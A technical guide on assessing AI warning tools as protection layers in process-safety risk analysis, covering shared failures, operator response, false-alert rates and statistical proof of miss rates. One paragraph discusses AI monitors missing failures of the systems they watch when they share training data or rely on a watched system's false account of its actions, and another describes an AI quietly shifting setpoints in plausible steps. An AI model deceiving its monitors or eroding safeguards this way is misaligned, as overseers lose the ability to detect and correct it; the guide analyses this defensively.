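A better model cannot raise the tool's credit above 1/β. Even if the vendor eliminated every failure that the tool does not share with the alarm, shared causes would still disable both with probability βp. The maximum credit is therefore 10 when β is 0.1 and 2 when β is 0.5.

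The formula suits two similar layers. If their PFDs are very different, βp depends on which layer's PFD is used for p. The analyst should then directly estimate the probability of each shared cause, such as a failed network switch or a missing crew, and use the total in place of βp.

### When a fault tree must replace LOPA

The formula can show how much a suspected dependence matters, but it does not make LOPA valid for dependent layers. Bridges and his co-authors say that if the layers are not independent, the analyst must use a fault tree, an event tree or both. Marszal also recommends fault trees for layers that share parts of a control system, although his company sells software for drawing them.

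A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause it. If two layers depend on the same component, its failure appears in both branches, and the calculation treats it as one event. The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident.

At the tank, suppose that the alarm layer's PFD of 0.1 consists of 0.09 for the crew and 0.01 for the alarm equipment. Suppose that the AI tool gives no warning on 7% of demands, because of its sensor, model or data path, and that a crew that ignores the alarm also ignores the tool. There are then two cut sets:

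- The loop fails, the crew does not respond and the trip fails: 0.1 × 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.0009 a year.
- The loop fails, the alarm equipment fails, the tool gives no warning and the trip fails: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.000007 a year.

The total is about 0.00091 overflows a year, compared with 0.001 without the tool, so the tool's true credit is about 1.1. The tool helps when the alarm equipment is broken and the crew is alert, but that combination is too rare to change the result much. The work-group rule gives almost the same answer without a fault tree.

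IEC 61511-1 also requires a quantitative analysis when the instrumented safeguards together must reduce the risk by a factor above 10,000. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a technical report on the standard's second edition, lists this requirement among the changes from the first. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* explains that the requirement applies whether the site uses one safety system, several, or interlocks in the control system. The site must first consider changing the process so that it no longer needs so much instrumented protection. If it still does, clause 9.2.7 requires the analysis to include common-cause failures and other dependencies.

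The tank is below this threshold because reducing 0.1 loop failures a year to 0.0001 overflows a year takes a factor of 1,000. A tank whose overflow could kill several people might have a limit of 0.000001 a year, which would take a factor of 100,000. Adding an AI tool to a LOPA worksheet would not be enough in that case.

### Errors that come from shared training data

A learned model can depend on the control system even if it has its own sensors, server and power supply. Most of a plant's stored data come from periods when the controller was working, so in the tank's records a rising level is nearly always followed by a closing valve and a return to normal. A model trained to forecast the level may learn that a rise corrects itself. It would then forecast a return to normal even when the valve has jammed, which is when the site needs the warning. The model's average accuracy would not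 reveal this error, because jammed valves are rare in the data.

The choice of training examples can have a similar effect. Suppose the vendor labels an event as dangerous only if it set off the high-level alarm. The model then learns to predict the alarm. It may do this well and have a high detection rate, but the events it detects would be ones the alarm already covers. It may still be unable to recognise an overflow in which the alarm fails to sound, because no such event was labelled as dangerous in the training data.

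Developers can reduce both problems by training the model on past control failures, periods of manual operation or simulated faults. They can also give it a physical check, such as comparing the flow into and out of the tank with the change in level. Credit should depend on how often the tool detects an overflow when the control loop has failed and the other layer has missed it.

The same test applies to two AI models. Models from different vendors can still miss the same events if they were trained on the same records, or if their training records contain no example of a certain fault. The analyst can measure this by running both models on the same test events and counting how many both miss.

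Suppose each model misses 20 of 200 simulated overflows. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about two of the same overflows. If they both miss 12 of the same overflows, the second model fails on 60% of the events that the first one missed. Its credit is then 1.7 instead of 10, which corresponds to a β of nearly 0.6. With only 20 misses, the true proportion could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%, but even 36% gives a credit below 3.

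The same calculation applies when developers use AI monitors to watch other AI systems, for example to check their outputs or block unsafe actions. A monitor that shares a base model or training data with the system it watches may miss the mistakes that system makes. A monitor may also rely on the watched system's own account of its actions, in which case a false account disables the check. The useful figure is the proportion of the watched system's failures that the monitor detects, because its accuracy across all outputs mostly reflects cases where nothing was wrong.

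### Should one system optimise and protect?

Koelemij argues that "autonomous systems should never become both optimizer and protector". He assumes that every operator, controller, sensor and piece of software will eventually be wrong, which is why process safety does not let the controller be the last protection layer. An autonomous AI system acts on a digital picture of the plant, and if that picture is stale or someone has manipulated it, the system can make decisions that are logical but unsafe. It may seem to work normally while it moves setpoints or delays repairs in small, plausible steps. If the same system also has to recognise danger, it will use the same picture to judge the result. Koelemij would therefore let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but not change trip settings or bypass safeguards.

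Existing practice does not always require complete separation. IEC 61511-1 allows a control system that can start an accident sequence to be credited as one protection layer against it, with a risk reduction factor of at most 10. The 61508 Association (2023) describes systems that run control and safety code on the same processor with logical separation, but warns that their independence is harder to demonstrate.

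The comparison supports Koelemij's case against using a single AI model in both roles. With conventional code, engineers can try to show that a fault in the control program cannot alter the safety program. A single learned model has no such boundary, because the same parameters produce both its operating decisions and its judgements about danger. If an error by that model starts the sequence, its warning should get a credit of 1.

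Putting the two roles in separate systems is still not enough. Suppose an optimiser raises the tank's normal level from 90% to 95% to use more of its capacity. If the tank fills by one percentage point a minute after a control failure, it will overflow in five minutes instead of ten. The alarm and the trip share no equipment with the optimiser, but the crew may have too little time to respond. The site needs fixed limits on the operating level as well as on the trip settings. Two separate AI systems could also satisfy Koelemij's rule yet miss the same events because they learned from the same data.

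Koelemij goes further and concludes that protection layers must be deterministic and separate from any adaptive or probabilistic decision-making. His argument about independence does not establish this, because an AI camera that has its own image sensor and only stops a machine does not optimise anything. Invanta's camera has a SIL 1 certificate for such a role. Deterministic logic is easier to test, which is a good reason to prefer it, but ease of testing affects how well a site can prove the layer's PFD, not whether the layer is independent. Koelemij presents the rule as a design principle based on long experience in process automation and gives no failure data for either kind of system.

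## Assess AI advice that a person must act on

If the tank tool's warning goes to the crew that already answers the high-level alarm, it adds no second layer, but it can make that crew's response better or worse. At a site with no credited alarm response, the warning and the person who acts on it might form the human layer. In both cases, the analyst has to assess the person as well as the software, using rules that engineers developed for ordinary alarms.

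### When a human response earns credit

The operator needs a clear signal, written instructions for responding to it, enough time, training, and regular drills. Bridges and colleagues also expect the site to keep and audit the drill results. The operator must be physically able to do the task, such as turning a stiff valve. *Human IPL* (Bridges, 2012) adds that a response does not count if it endangers the responder. A response that requires walking past an overflowing petrol tank to reach the valve would not count.

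A response that meets these conditions usually gets a PFD of 0.1. Bridges and colleagues accept this value on expert judgement if four statements are all false:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The response has no explicit criteria or instructions.
- The response involves several people.
- The operator gets no feedback on whether the action is working.

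If any of them is true, the site has to calculate the PFD or measure it in drills. The calculation starts from the lowest error probability the method allows, 0.0008, and multiplies it by factors for practice and working conditions. Most of these factors come from SPAR-H, a method the American nuclear regulator published in 2005. The practice factor is about (250/n)^0.6, where n is the number of times each operator practises or performs the response per year.

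With one practice a year, the factor is about 27 and the error probability is 0.022. High stress doubles this probability, and the slight fatigue that Bridges and colleagues consider normal in the process industry doubles it again to 0.088, just low enough for a PFD of 0.1. If the display has some unclear labels, the probability doubles once more to 0.18, which is too high to credit the response. The site could therefore lose a human layer because an AI screen is slightly confusing. A screen that makes the diagnosis obvious multiplies the error probability by 0.2.

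Drills test the operator's response more directly. Three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, ran drills for 12 alarms. They handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed what they did. The operators succeeded in all 98 drills. The average time for each alarm was between 2.2 and 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

If the drills are treated as one sample, 98 successes are compatible with a true failure probability of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate from drills to allow for the stress of a real event, which raises this upper limit to about 6%. The results therefore support a PFD of 0.1 but not 0.01. The drills also did not test the whole layer, because the card replaced the alarm and the companies did not test whether operators would notice a real alarm.

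Bridges and Casarez (2020), in *LOPA in Action*, require success in 90% of recorded drills for a PFD of 0.1, and 99% for 0.01. Bridges and colleagues (2026) are stricter and do not allow a human layer in LOPA to have a PFD below 0.1. They put the error rate for diagnosing and answering a critical alarm at about one in ten "or a little better", even in excellent working conditions. A site that wants to claim a lower PFD would need a detailed human reliability analysis as well as the drill records.

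Few sites have such records. Most companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with recognise that they must test instruments, but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Many operators therefore have a credit of 10 based on weaker evidence than an assessor would accept from an AI vendor.

### Compare the time needed with the time available

The time available runs from when the measurement reaches the alarm limit until no action can prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues call this the maximum allowable response time. They usually want it to be at most half the time the process takes to cause harm, which leaves a margin. They also want it to be more than 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room.

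The analyst then checks that:

detection + diagnosis + action + process response < time allowed

Detection ends when a person notices the problem, so it includes delays in the instruments and the software. For diagnosis, Bridges and colleagues use a fixed 5 minutes for an unambiguous signal in a simple process, and 10 minutes if the operator has to work out the cause in a complex one. Both values assume a staffed control room and a troubleshooting guide. A response that requires diagnosis of a novel fault gets no credit in LOPA. They ask at least two senior operators and a process engineer to estimate the action time. Process response is the delay before the action takes effect, such as the time the inlet valve takes to close. An analyst can either count this delay as part of the response time or subtract it from the time allowed, but not both.

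The 10-minute value goes back to a 1983 handbook for nuclear control rooms. It suggested a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and a 99% chance within 40 minutes.

As an illustration, suppose the tank's control loop fails and the level rises slowly from its normal 90%, by one percentage point every five minutes. The alarm sounds at 92%, 40 minutes before an overflow, so the time allowed is 20 minutes. The AI tool warns six minutes before the alarm and lists three possible causes.

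| Minutes | High-level alarm | AI warning with three causes | AI warning with one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Diagnosis | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Action at the tank | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Process response | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 18 |
| Time allowed | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Margin | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The six extra minutes add only three to the time allowed because the rule halves them. The operator takes seven minutes longer to notice and work through the list of causes than the alarm, so no margin is left. If the tool instead gives an instruction to close the inlet valve, the margin is one minute longer than with the alarm.

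The analyst should use the shortest warning time that the site is prepared to rely on. An average, such as the 12 minutes reported from the TotalEnergies pilot, may include warnings that came too late to help.

### Check the advice against each condition

Many AI tools display a probability, a trend or a list of likely causes. These outputs may help an engineer who has an hour to investigate, but they are poor triggers for an emergency response.

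| Condition | Common problem with AI advice | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | A risk score drifts between 40% and 70%, with no obvious moment to act | Set a fixed threshold that sounds an alarm |
| One defined action | Each suggested cause has a different response | Give one safe action that works for every cause |
| Enough time | The operator has to read an explanation first | Put the action at the top and the explanation on another screen |
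| Training | The wording changes from one event to the next | Use fixed messages for credited responses |
| Drills | The site cannot make the warning appear on request | Ask the vendor for a replay or simulation mode |
| Records | The software logs its alerts but not what people did | Record the response, the time taken and the outcome |

In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent called Daphne. The basic version of its explanations consisted of qualitative likelihood scores. A control room operator would learn from such a score how likely a cause is, but not which valve to close.

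The operator often does not need to know the cause at first. Closing the inlet valve stops the tank from overfilling whether the transmitter, the controller or the control valve has failed. The troubleshooting guides that Bridges and colleagues recommend begin with the immediate action. The operator then decides whether the alarm is real, finds the cause and fixes it. An AI explanation is mainly useful for these later steps, and a site can use it for them without making the credited response depend on it.

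### Calculate how many alerts will be real

The tank's control loop fails about once in ten years. If the AI tool gives one false alert a week, it will give 520 in that time, so only about 1 alert in 520 is real. Better detection would hardly change this ratio, but fewer false alerts when the tank is fine would improve it.

| False alerts | Number in ten years | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
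| One a day | 3,650 | About 1 in 3,650 |
| One a week | 520 | About 1 in 520 |
| One a month | 120 | About 1 in 120 |
| One a year | 10 | About 1 in 11 |

A vendor could describe one false alert a week as excellent accuracy. If the model checks the tank once a minute, it makes 10,080 checks a week, so one false alert means it is right 99.99% of the time.

With four rotating crews, each crew would see 13 false alerts a year and, on average, one real event in 40 years, so many operators would never see a real one. They could reasonably finish what they are doing before looking at an alert, because nearly every alert would be false. But if this habit makes them respond too late to one real event in four, the PFD of the human layer is at least 0.25, however well they perform in drills where they know the alert matters.

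Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but makes the tool warn later and miss more events. The site should choose the threshold before it measures detection rate, warning time and operator response, because changing the threshold alters all three.

Other alarms also compete for the operator's attention. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people on a formaldehyde plant simulator and analysed results from 87. One of the three scenarios included an alarm flood, in which many alarms arrive close together. In that scenario, people whose alarms were ranked by priority made significantly fewer errors than people with unranked alarms (p = 0.034), even though the number of alarms did not differ significantly. This was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, so it could be due to chance.

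The alarm flood is still worth taking seriously. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the team's earlier paper on the experiment, reports that a supervisor advised participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the others. A site that adds AI alerts should include them in its alarm priorities instead of putting them in a separate window that competes for operators' attention.

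### What happened when operators used AI advice

The same experiment tested AI advice. Two groups of 21 people used ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and one group also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its possible consequences and listed the steps to recover. Amazu and colleagues compared the groups in each scenario.

| Scenario | Speed with AI advice | Difference in error rate |
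|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery | None detected (p = 1) |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction, response and recovery | None detected (p = 1) |
| Temperature control fails, with an alarm flood | No significant change | Not significant (p = 0.176) |

The AI group also had less severe outcomes in the nitrogen scenario (p = 0.004). These benefits matter, particularly at a plant where time is short. But PFD measures how often people fail, which did not change significantly in the experiment. In the hardest scenario, the only significant effect was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

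The groups were too small to rule out a useful reduction in errors. Even if one group had made no errors and the other had made four, the difference would not have been statistically significant in an exact test. The results therefore justify neither a lower PFD nor the conclusion that the AI advice had no effect on errors.

The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. They had an hour of training followed by an hour of scenarios, and every scenario contained a real fault. They had no chance to grow tired of false alerts, as a crew might after a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also used novices in its control-room research, but it checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. A plant considering credit for AI advice would need a similar check with its own crews.

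During the sessions, Amazu and colleagues observed that several participants did not notice the AI suggestion immediately, and that some skipped crucial steps while following it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. Some used it only when they had too little time to work through the normal procedure. Each of these problems would increase the PFD of a layer that relied on the advice.

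### Automation bias and joint performance

People can also trust a tool too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for other evidence. In an error of omission, an operator fails to act because the tool gave no warning. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. At the tank, a crew might dismiss the high-level alarm because the AI screen is still green, or follow the AI's advice to divert petrol into a tank that another gauge shows is nearly full.

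In the classic experiment, which predates modern AI, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Students with the aid did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

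Later evidence also counts against assuming that a person and an AI system will catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of these tasks resemble control-room work, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

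The formaldehyde experiment had no condition in which the AI acted alone, so it cannot settle the question for control rooms. An analyst should therefore measure how often the operator and tool fail together rather than multiply their separate failure probabilities.

### When earlier warning improves an existing layer

The case for an advisory tool is strongest when operators would perform a response well but lack the time to complete it. Suppose an alarm leaves only four minutes to act, so the crew gets no credit. An AI warning 20 minutes earlier could give the response a PFD near 0.1. But the crew would depend on the tool for the extra time, so the tool's misses count too. If the tool misses 5% of events, as assumed earlier, the PFD is again about 0.145, too high for a credit of 10. To claim that credit, the site would need a tool that misses fewer events and a crew shown to fail less than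 10% of the time.

At the tank, the crew already has a credit of 10, so there is less to gain. In the earlier fault tree, the alarm layer's PFD of 0.1 consisted of 0.09 for the crew and 0.01 for the equipment. SPAR-H, as adapted by Bridges and colleagues, multiplies the error probability by between 0.1 and 0.5 if the operator has more than twice the expected time and more than 20 minutes. If the AI warning halved the crew's failures, the layer's PFD would fall to 0.055 and the tank would overflow 0.00055 times a year. The improvement is worthwhile, but the overflow frequency would still be more than five times the limit of 0.0001.

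That figure assumes that the warning always arrives. With a tool that gives no warning on 7% of demands, the crew's failure probability would be:

0.93 × 0.045 + 0.07 × 0.09 ≈ 0.048

A crew that has come to rely on the tool may respond less well to the alarm when the tool is silent. If the crew fails in half of those cases, its overall failure probability rises to 0.077, and most of the tool's benefit is lost. If it fails in more than about 69% of them, the tank is at greater risk than it would be without the tool.

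Drills therefore have to include both events the tool detects and events it misses. Some should also present a false warning, wrong advice, or a correct warning during an alarm flood. The message should appear on the normal screen while the operator is doing other work, not on a card, which would skip the step that several participants in the simulator study got wrong. Bridges splits the validation of a human layer into testing the equipment up to the alarm and drilling the person. For an AI warning, the equipment test has to cover the sensor, the data path, the model and the screen.

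The number of drills needed depends on the PFD claimed for the crew. The table below assumes no failures, 95% confidence, an error rate doubled to account for stress, and 20 operators who each do one drill a year.

| PFD claimed for the crew | Drills without a failure | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 119 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 598 | 30 |

This is a stricter standard than the 90% or 99% success rate that Bridges and Casarez require, because it accounts for luck in a small sample. The drills must represent the mix of events that the crew will face. A site cannot reach 119 by repeating the easy case in which the tool gives a correct warning and nothing else is happening.

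Even 119 successful drills would not lower the PFD in an ordinary LOPA, because Bridges and colleagues do not accept a PFD below 0.1 for a human response. The site could use the lower value in a detailed human reliability analysis if the alarm equipment also supported it. Otherwise, it should leave the tank's alarm layer at 0.1 and record the earlier warning as a comment.

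## Estimate how often the tool will miss a real event

The calculations so far use the 5% miss rate from the vendor's test cases. The PFD has to describe real demands at this tank, which are rare, may differ from those cases, and leave limited time to act.

### Take the vendor's 95% apart

The analyst should ask which events the vendor tested the tool on, how many of them were independent, what alert threshold the tool used, and how much warning it gave.

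Suppose the vendor simulated 200 overflows and the tool detected 190. The control valve stuck gradually in 150 of the 200 overflows and jammed open at once in the other 50. The site expects half of its real demands to be sudden, and it needs a higher alert threshold than the vendor used because the vendor's threshold would produce a false alert every day. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

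| What counts as a detection | Gradual faults detected, of 150 | Sudden faults detected, of 50 | Miss rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert, in the vendor's mix of events | 148 | 42 | 5% | 20 |
| Any alert, in the site's mix of events | 148 | 42 | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| An alert at the site's threshold | 144 | 36 | 16% | 6.3 |
| An alert that leaves the crew enough time | 141 | 30 | 23% | 4.3 |

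The credit of 4.3 is for the detection alone, before the other links in the chain.

The analyst can trust the miss rate less if the test events are not independent. If all 200 events were independent, 10 misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. But the vendor may have simulated 20 faults ten times each, and the tool may have missed all ten versions of one fault. That would amount to one miss in 20 independent events, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

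Vendors also quote the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real event than to a randomly chosen normal period, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a plant uses only one.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested software that detects cars in laser scans and rejects detections it is too uncertain about. In one comparison, they chose the rejection threshold in clear weather and used it unchanged in rain. AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average share of accepted detections that were wrong also rose, from 9% to 17%. They measured wrong detections rather than missed cars, and had only 24 scenes with rain. Still,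 the miss rate at a fixed threshold could change in the same way while AUROC stays the same.

### Convert the miss rate per reading into one per demand

An analyst might also mistake a model's miss rate per prediction for its PFD. The two differ because a model that checks the tank once a minute makes many predictions during one overflow.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the conversion for an aircraft system that detects no-entry signs and warns the pilots while they taxi. The system examines 12 images in the time available and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. Pai allows the model to miss the sign in 10% of images. If the images were independent, the system would fail only when the model missed seven or more of the 12:

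P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ for k = 7 to 12 ≈ 0.00005

The formula predicts a failure probability of 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted 0.0002 per taxi operation. But consecutive images show nearly the same scene, and a trained model always produces the same output for the same input. If a model missed every image of one sign in ten and no images of the others, its miss rate per image would also be 10%, but it would fail on one demand in ten, 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts.

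Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He uses the formula to set requirements for the model and says that the formula cannot verify whether the finished system meets them. An assessor should therefore count missed signs rather than missed images.

A frozen level reading at the tank could mislead the model at every check until the overflow. Each overflow should therefore count as one trial, scored by whether a usable warning arrived in time.

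### Calculate how many trials are needed

Suppose the tool misses a real event with probability p. It will get through n independent trials without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true value is below p, the analyst needs enough trials that a tool as bad as p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29. When p is small, 3/p is a convenient approximation. The table also shows how many trials the site needs if it allows one miss, and how long the tank would take to produce enough real demands at 0.1 a year.

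| Miss probability to be shown | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Years of real demands, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 290 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 2,990 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 29,950 |

Before the trials begin, the site has to decide how many misses it will allow. If it keeps testing until the ratio looks good enough, the confidence will be lower than 95%.

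Twenty-nine trials of the tool are too few to support a PFD of 0.1 for the complete layer, because the sensor, crew and valve can also fail. If those failures account for half of the 0.1, the tool's own miss probability must be below 0.05, and showing that takes 59 trials.

A non-binding annex of IEC 61508 has a similar table for existing software, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). At 95% confidence, the table lists 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 3,000 for SIL 2. The annex uses the strict end of each band, so its SIL 1 figure corresponds to a PFD of 0.01. A credit of 10 corresponds to a PFD of 0.1 and needs only a tenth as many demands, or about 30.

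Even so, one tank would need 290 years to produce 29 real demands. A vendor with 100 similar tanks could collect them in about three years if all the tanks ran the same version of the model. Most sites will have to rely on replayed or simulated events, which can easily violate the assumptions behind the formula.

### Check the assumptions behind the number

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real demands, and that the model stays the same.

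Patel and Jung's data show how much it matters whether trials are independent. One of their two datasets has 6,019 frames, taken half a second apart from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. They checked 240 times whether a threshold chosen in one condition kept the share of wrong detections within a limit in another. Of these checks, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted each frame as a trial, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording as one. For a limit of 0.01, they needed at least 299 independent recordings just to choose a threshold.

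Simulated faults have the same weakness. Suppose a vendor simulates ten faults 30 times each, changing only the noise on the signals, and the tool detects all 300. A rough formula for the equivalent number of independent trials is:

effective trials = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of runs, k is the number of copies of each fault, and ρ is the correlation between results for copies of the same fault. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent trials and support an upper bound of 0.14 on the miss probability. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to ten trials, and the bound rises to 0.26. Treating all 300 runs as independent would give a bound of 0.01.

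Trials can also depend on the ones before them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which a failure changes the probability that the next trial fails. If x is the overall failure probability and λ is the probability that one failure follows another, then:

P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − x) × (1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

A tool with x = 0.1 passes 29 independent trials only 5% of the time. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in long runs, it passes 66% of the time. Failures could come in runs like this if the site did all its trials in one week, with the same sensors and weather. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between trials can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

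To be representative, the trials should be a random sample of the demands that engineers expect at the site. Engineers often prefer difficult cases, which can reveal faults sooner, but the pass rate on those cases is not a PFD. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, also finds no general rule that chosen scenarios produce a safer vehicle than random ones. Random sampling can be difficult in practice. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often have a different distribution from real operation and that collecting enough labelled data takes a long time. The paper recommends adding simulations. If engineers know roughly how often each kind of fault occurs at the site, they can also reweight the results, as in the example of gradual and sudden faults.

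The model must stay the same because the trials are evidence only about the version tested. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after a failure, and after any change to the software unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. If the vendor retrains the model on the events it missed and then repeats the same 299 trials, a perfect score is weak evidence because the model has learned from those events, so the vendor needs new ones. Retraining can also make a model worse at rare events. The introduction to TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes how reinforcing common observations can steer a model away from behaviour that is less frequent but real.

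### Limits of proving reliability by testing

The classic paper on this problem is by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They were concerned with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If software has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and the assessor has no other reason to trust it, they calculate the probability that it will survive a further t hours as:

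t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has only an even chance of running without failing for as long again as it already has. An assessor would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it even odds of running for another billion.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

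A tool's good record at other plants adds less confidence than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about its success rate, the expected probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The same formula can apply to a vendor's tool that has worked at ten plants, and it gives an expected probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the tool will work at the eleventh. Even this figure assumes that the new plant is like the other ten.

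Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the basic message of their earlier work still held. They also corrected other writers who had cited them as saying that nobody can demonstrate a PFD below 0.0001 or 0.00001. They had set no fixed limit, and what an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the scoring of results were correct.

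The tank site has an easier task than an aircraft manufacturer because it needs a PFD of only about 0.1. It can run 59 or even 299 simulated overflows. Showing that the simulator reproduces the plant will be harder, including sensors that freeze, values that the historian fills in, and operators who switch the loop to manual.

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because software does not wear out and so, they argue, has no failure rate in the sense that a valve does. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a safety assessment likewise cannot use software failure rates in the way it uses hardware ones.

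The usual reply is that the software is deterministic but the demands are not. Nobody knows which fault will occur next at the tank, so there is some probability that the tool cannot detect it. In the leap-day example, if demands arrive on random days, the program fails on about one demand in 1,461, and a claimed PFD of 0.01 would be true. The objection is stronger when several layers or sites use the same program, because they would all fail on the same day. It also applies when conditions change after the tests. A PFD from trials is therefore meaningful only for a stated mix of demands, and it does not show whether the tool will fail at the same time as another layer.

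### Combine the trials with earlier evidence

Bayesian methods use what the analyst already knew, which the trial formula ignores. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible PFD seems before the trials, and updates it with the results.

In the simplest version, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the trials. The average estimate after the trials is (misses + 1)/(trials + 2). After 29 trials without a miss, this is 1/31, or about 0.03. The probability that the true value is below 0.1 is about 96%, so this prior gives nearly the same result as the trial formula.

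A more informative prior is hard to justify in full, because few experts can say how likely every possible PFD is. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that avoids this problem, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The expert makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the PFD is no higher than 0.01". Among all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

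Let θ be the expert's confidence that the PFD is at most ε, and let b be the PFD that the site wants to claim. For trials without a failure, the worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. The confidence that the PFD is no higher than b is then:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

The table applies this to the AI tool's own miss probability, with ε = 0.01 and b = 0.1.

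| Prior confidence that the tool misses at most 1% | Trials without a miss for 95% confidence in at most 10% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 46 |
| 50% | 31 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 8 |

Prior evidence saves many trials only if it is strong. If the site is 50% confident before testing that the tool meets its target, it needs slightly more trials than the 29 from the simple formula. If it is 90% confident, it needs eight, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the 90%. A vendor's assurance cannot justify that figure, but trials of the same model on similar tanks might, if someone independent of the vendor scored them.

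Salako and Zhao also warn that when trials may be correlated, a long run of successes can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the system if that confidence was too low beforehand. A perfect record could mean that the system is reliable, or that its failures are rare but come in long runs, and more successes may make the second explanation relatively more likely. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to work out how much prior confidence they need before paying for the tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

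Researchers have also applied these methods to machine learning. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to build confidence in a network's PFD from its operating record. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) combines evidence of how often each kind of input occurs in service with evidence of how robust the classifier's answers are.

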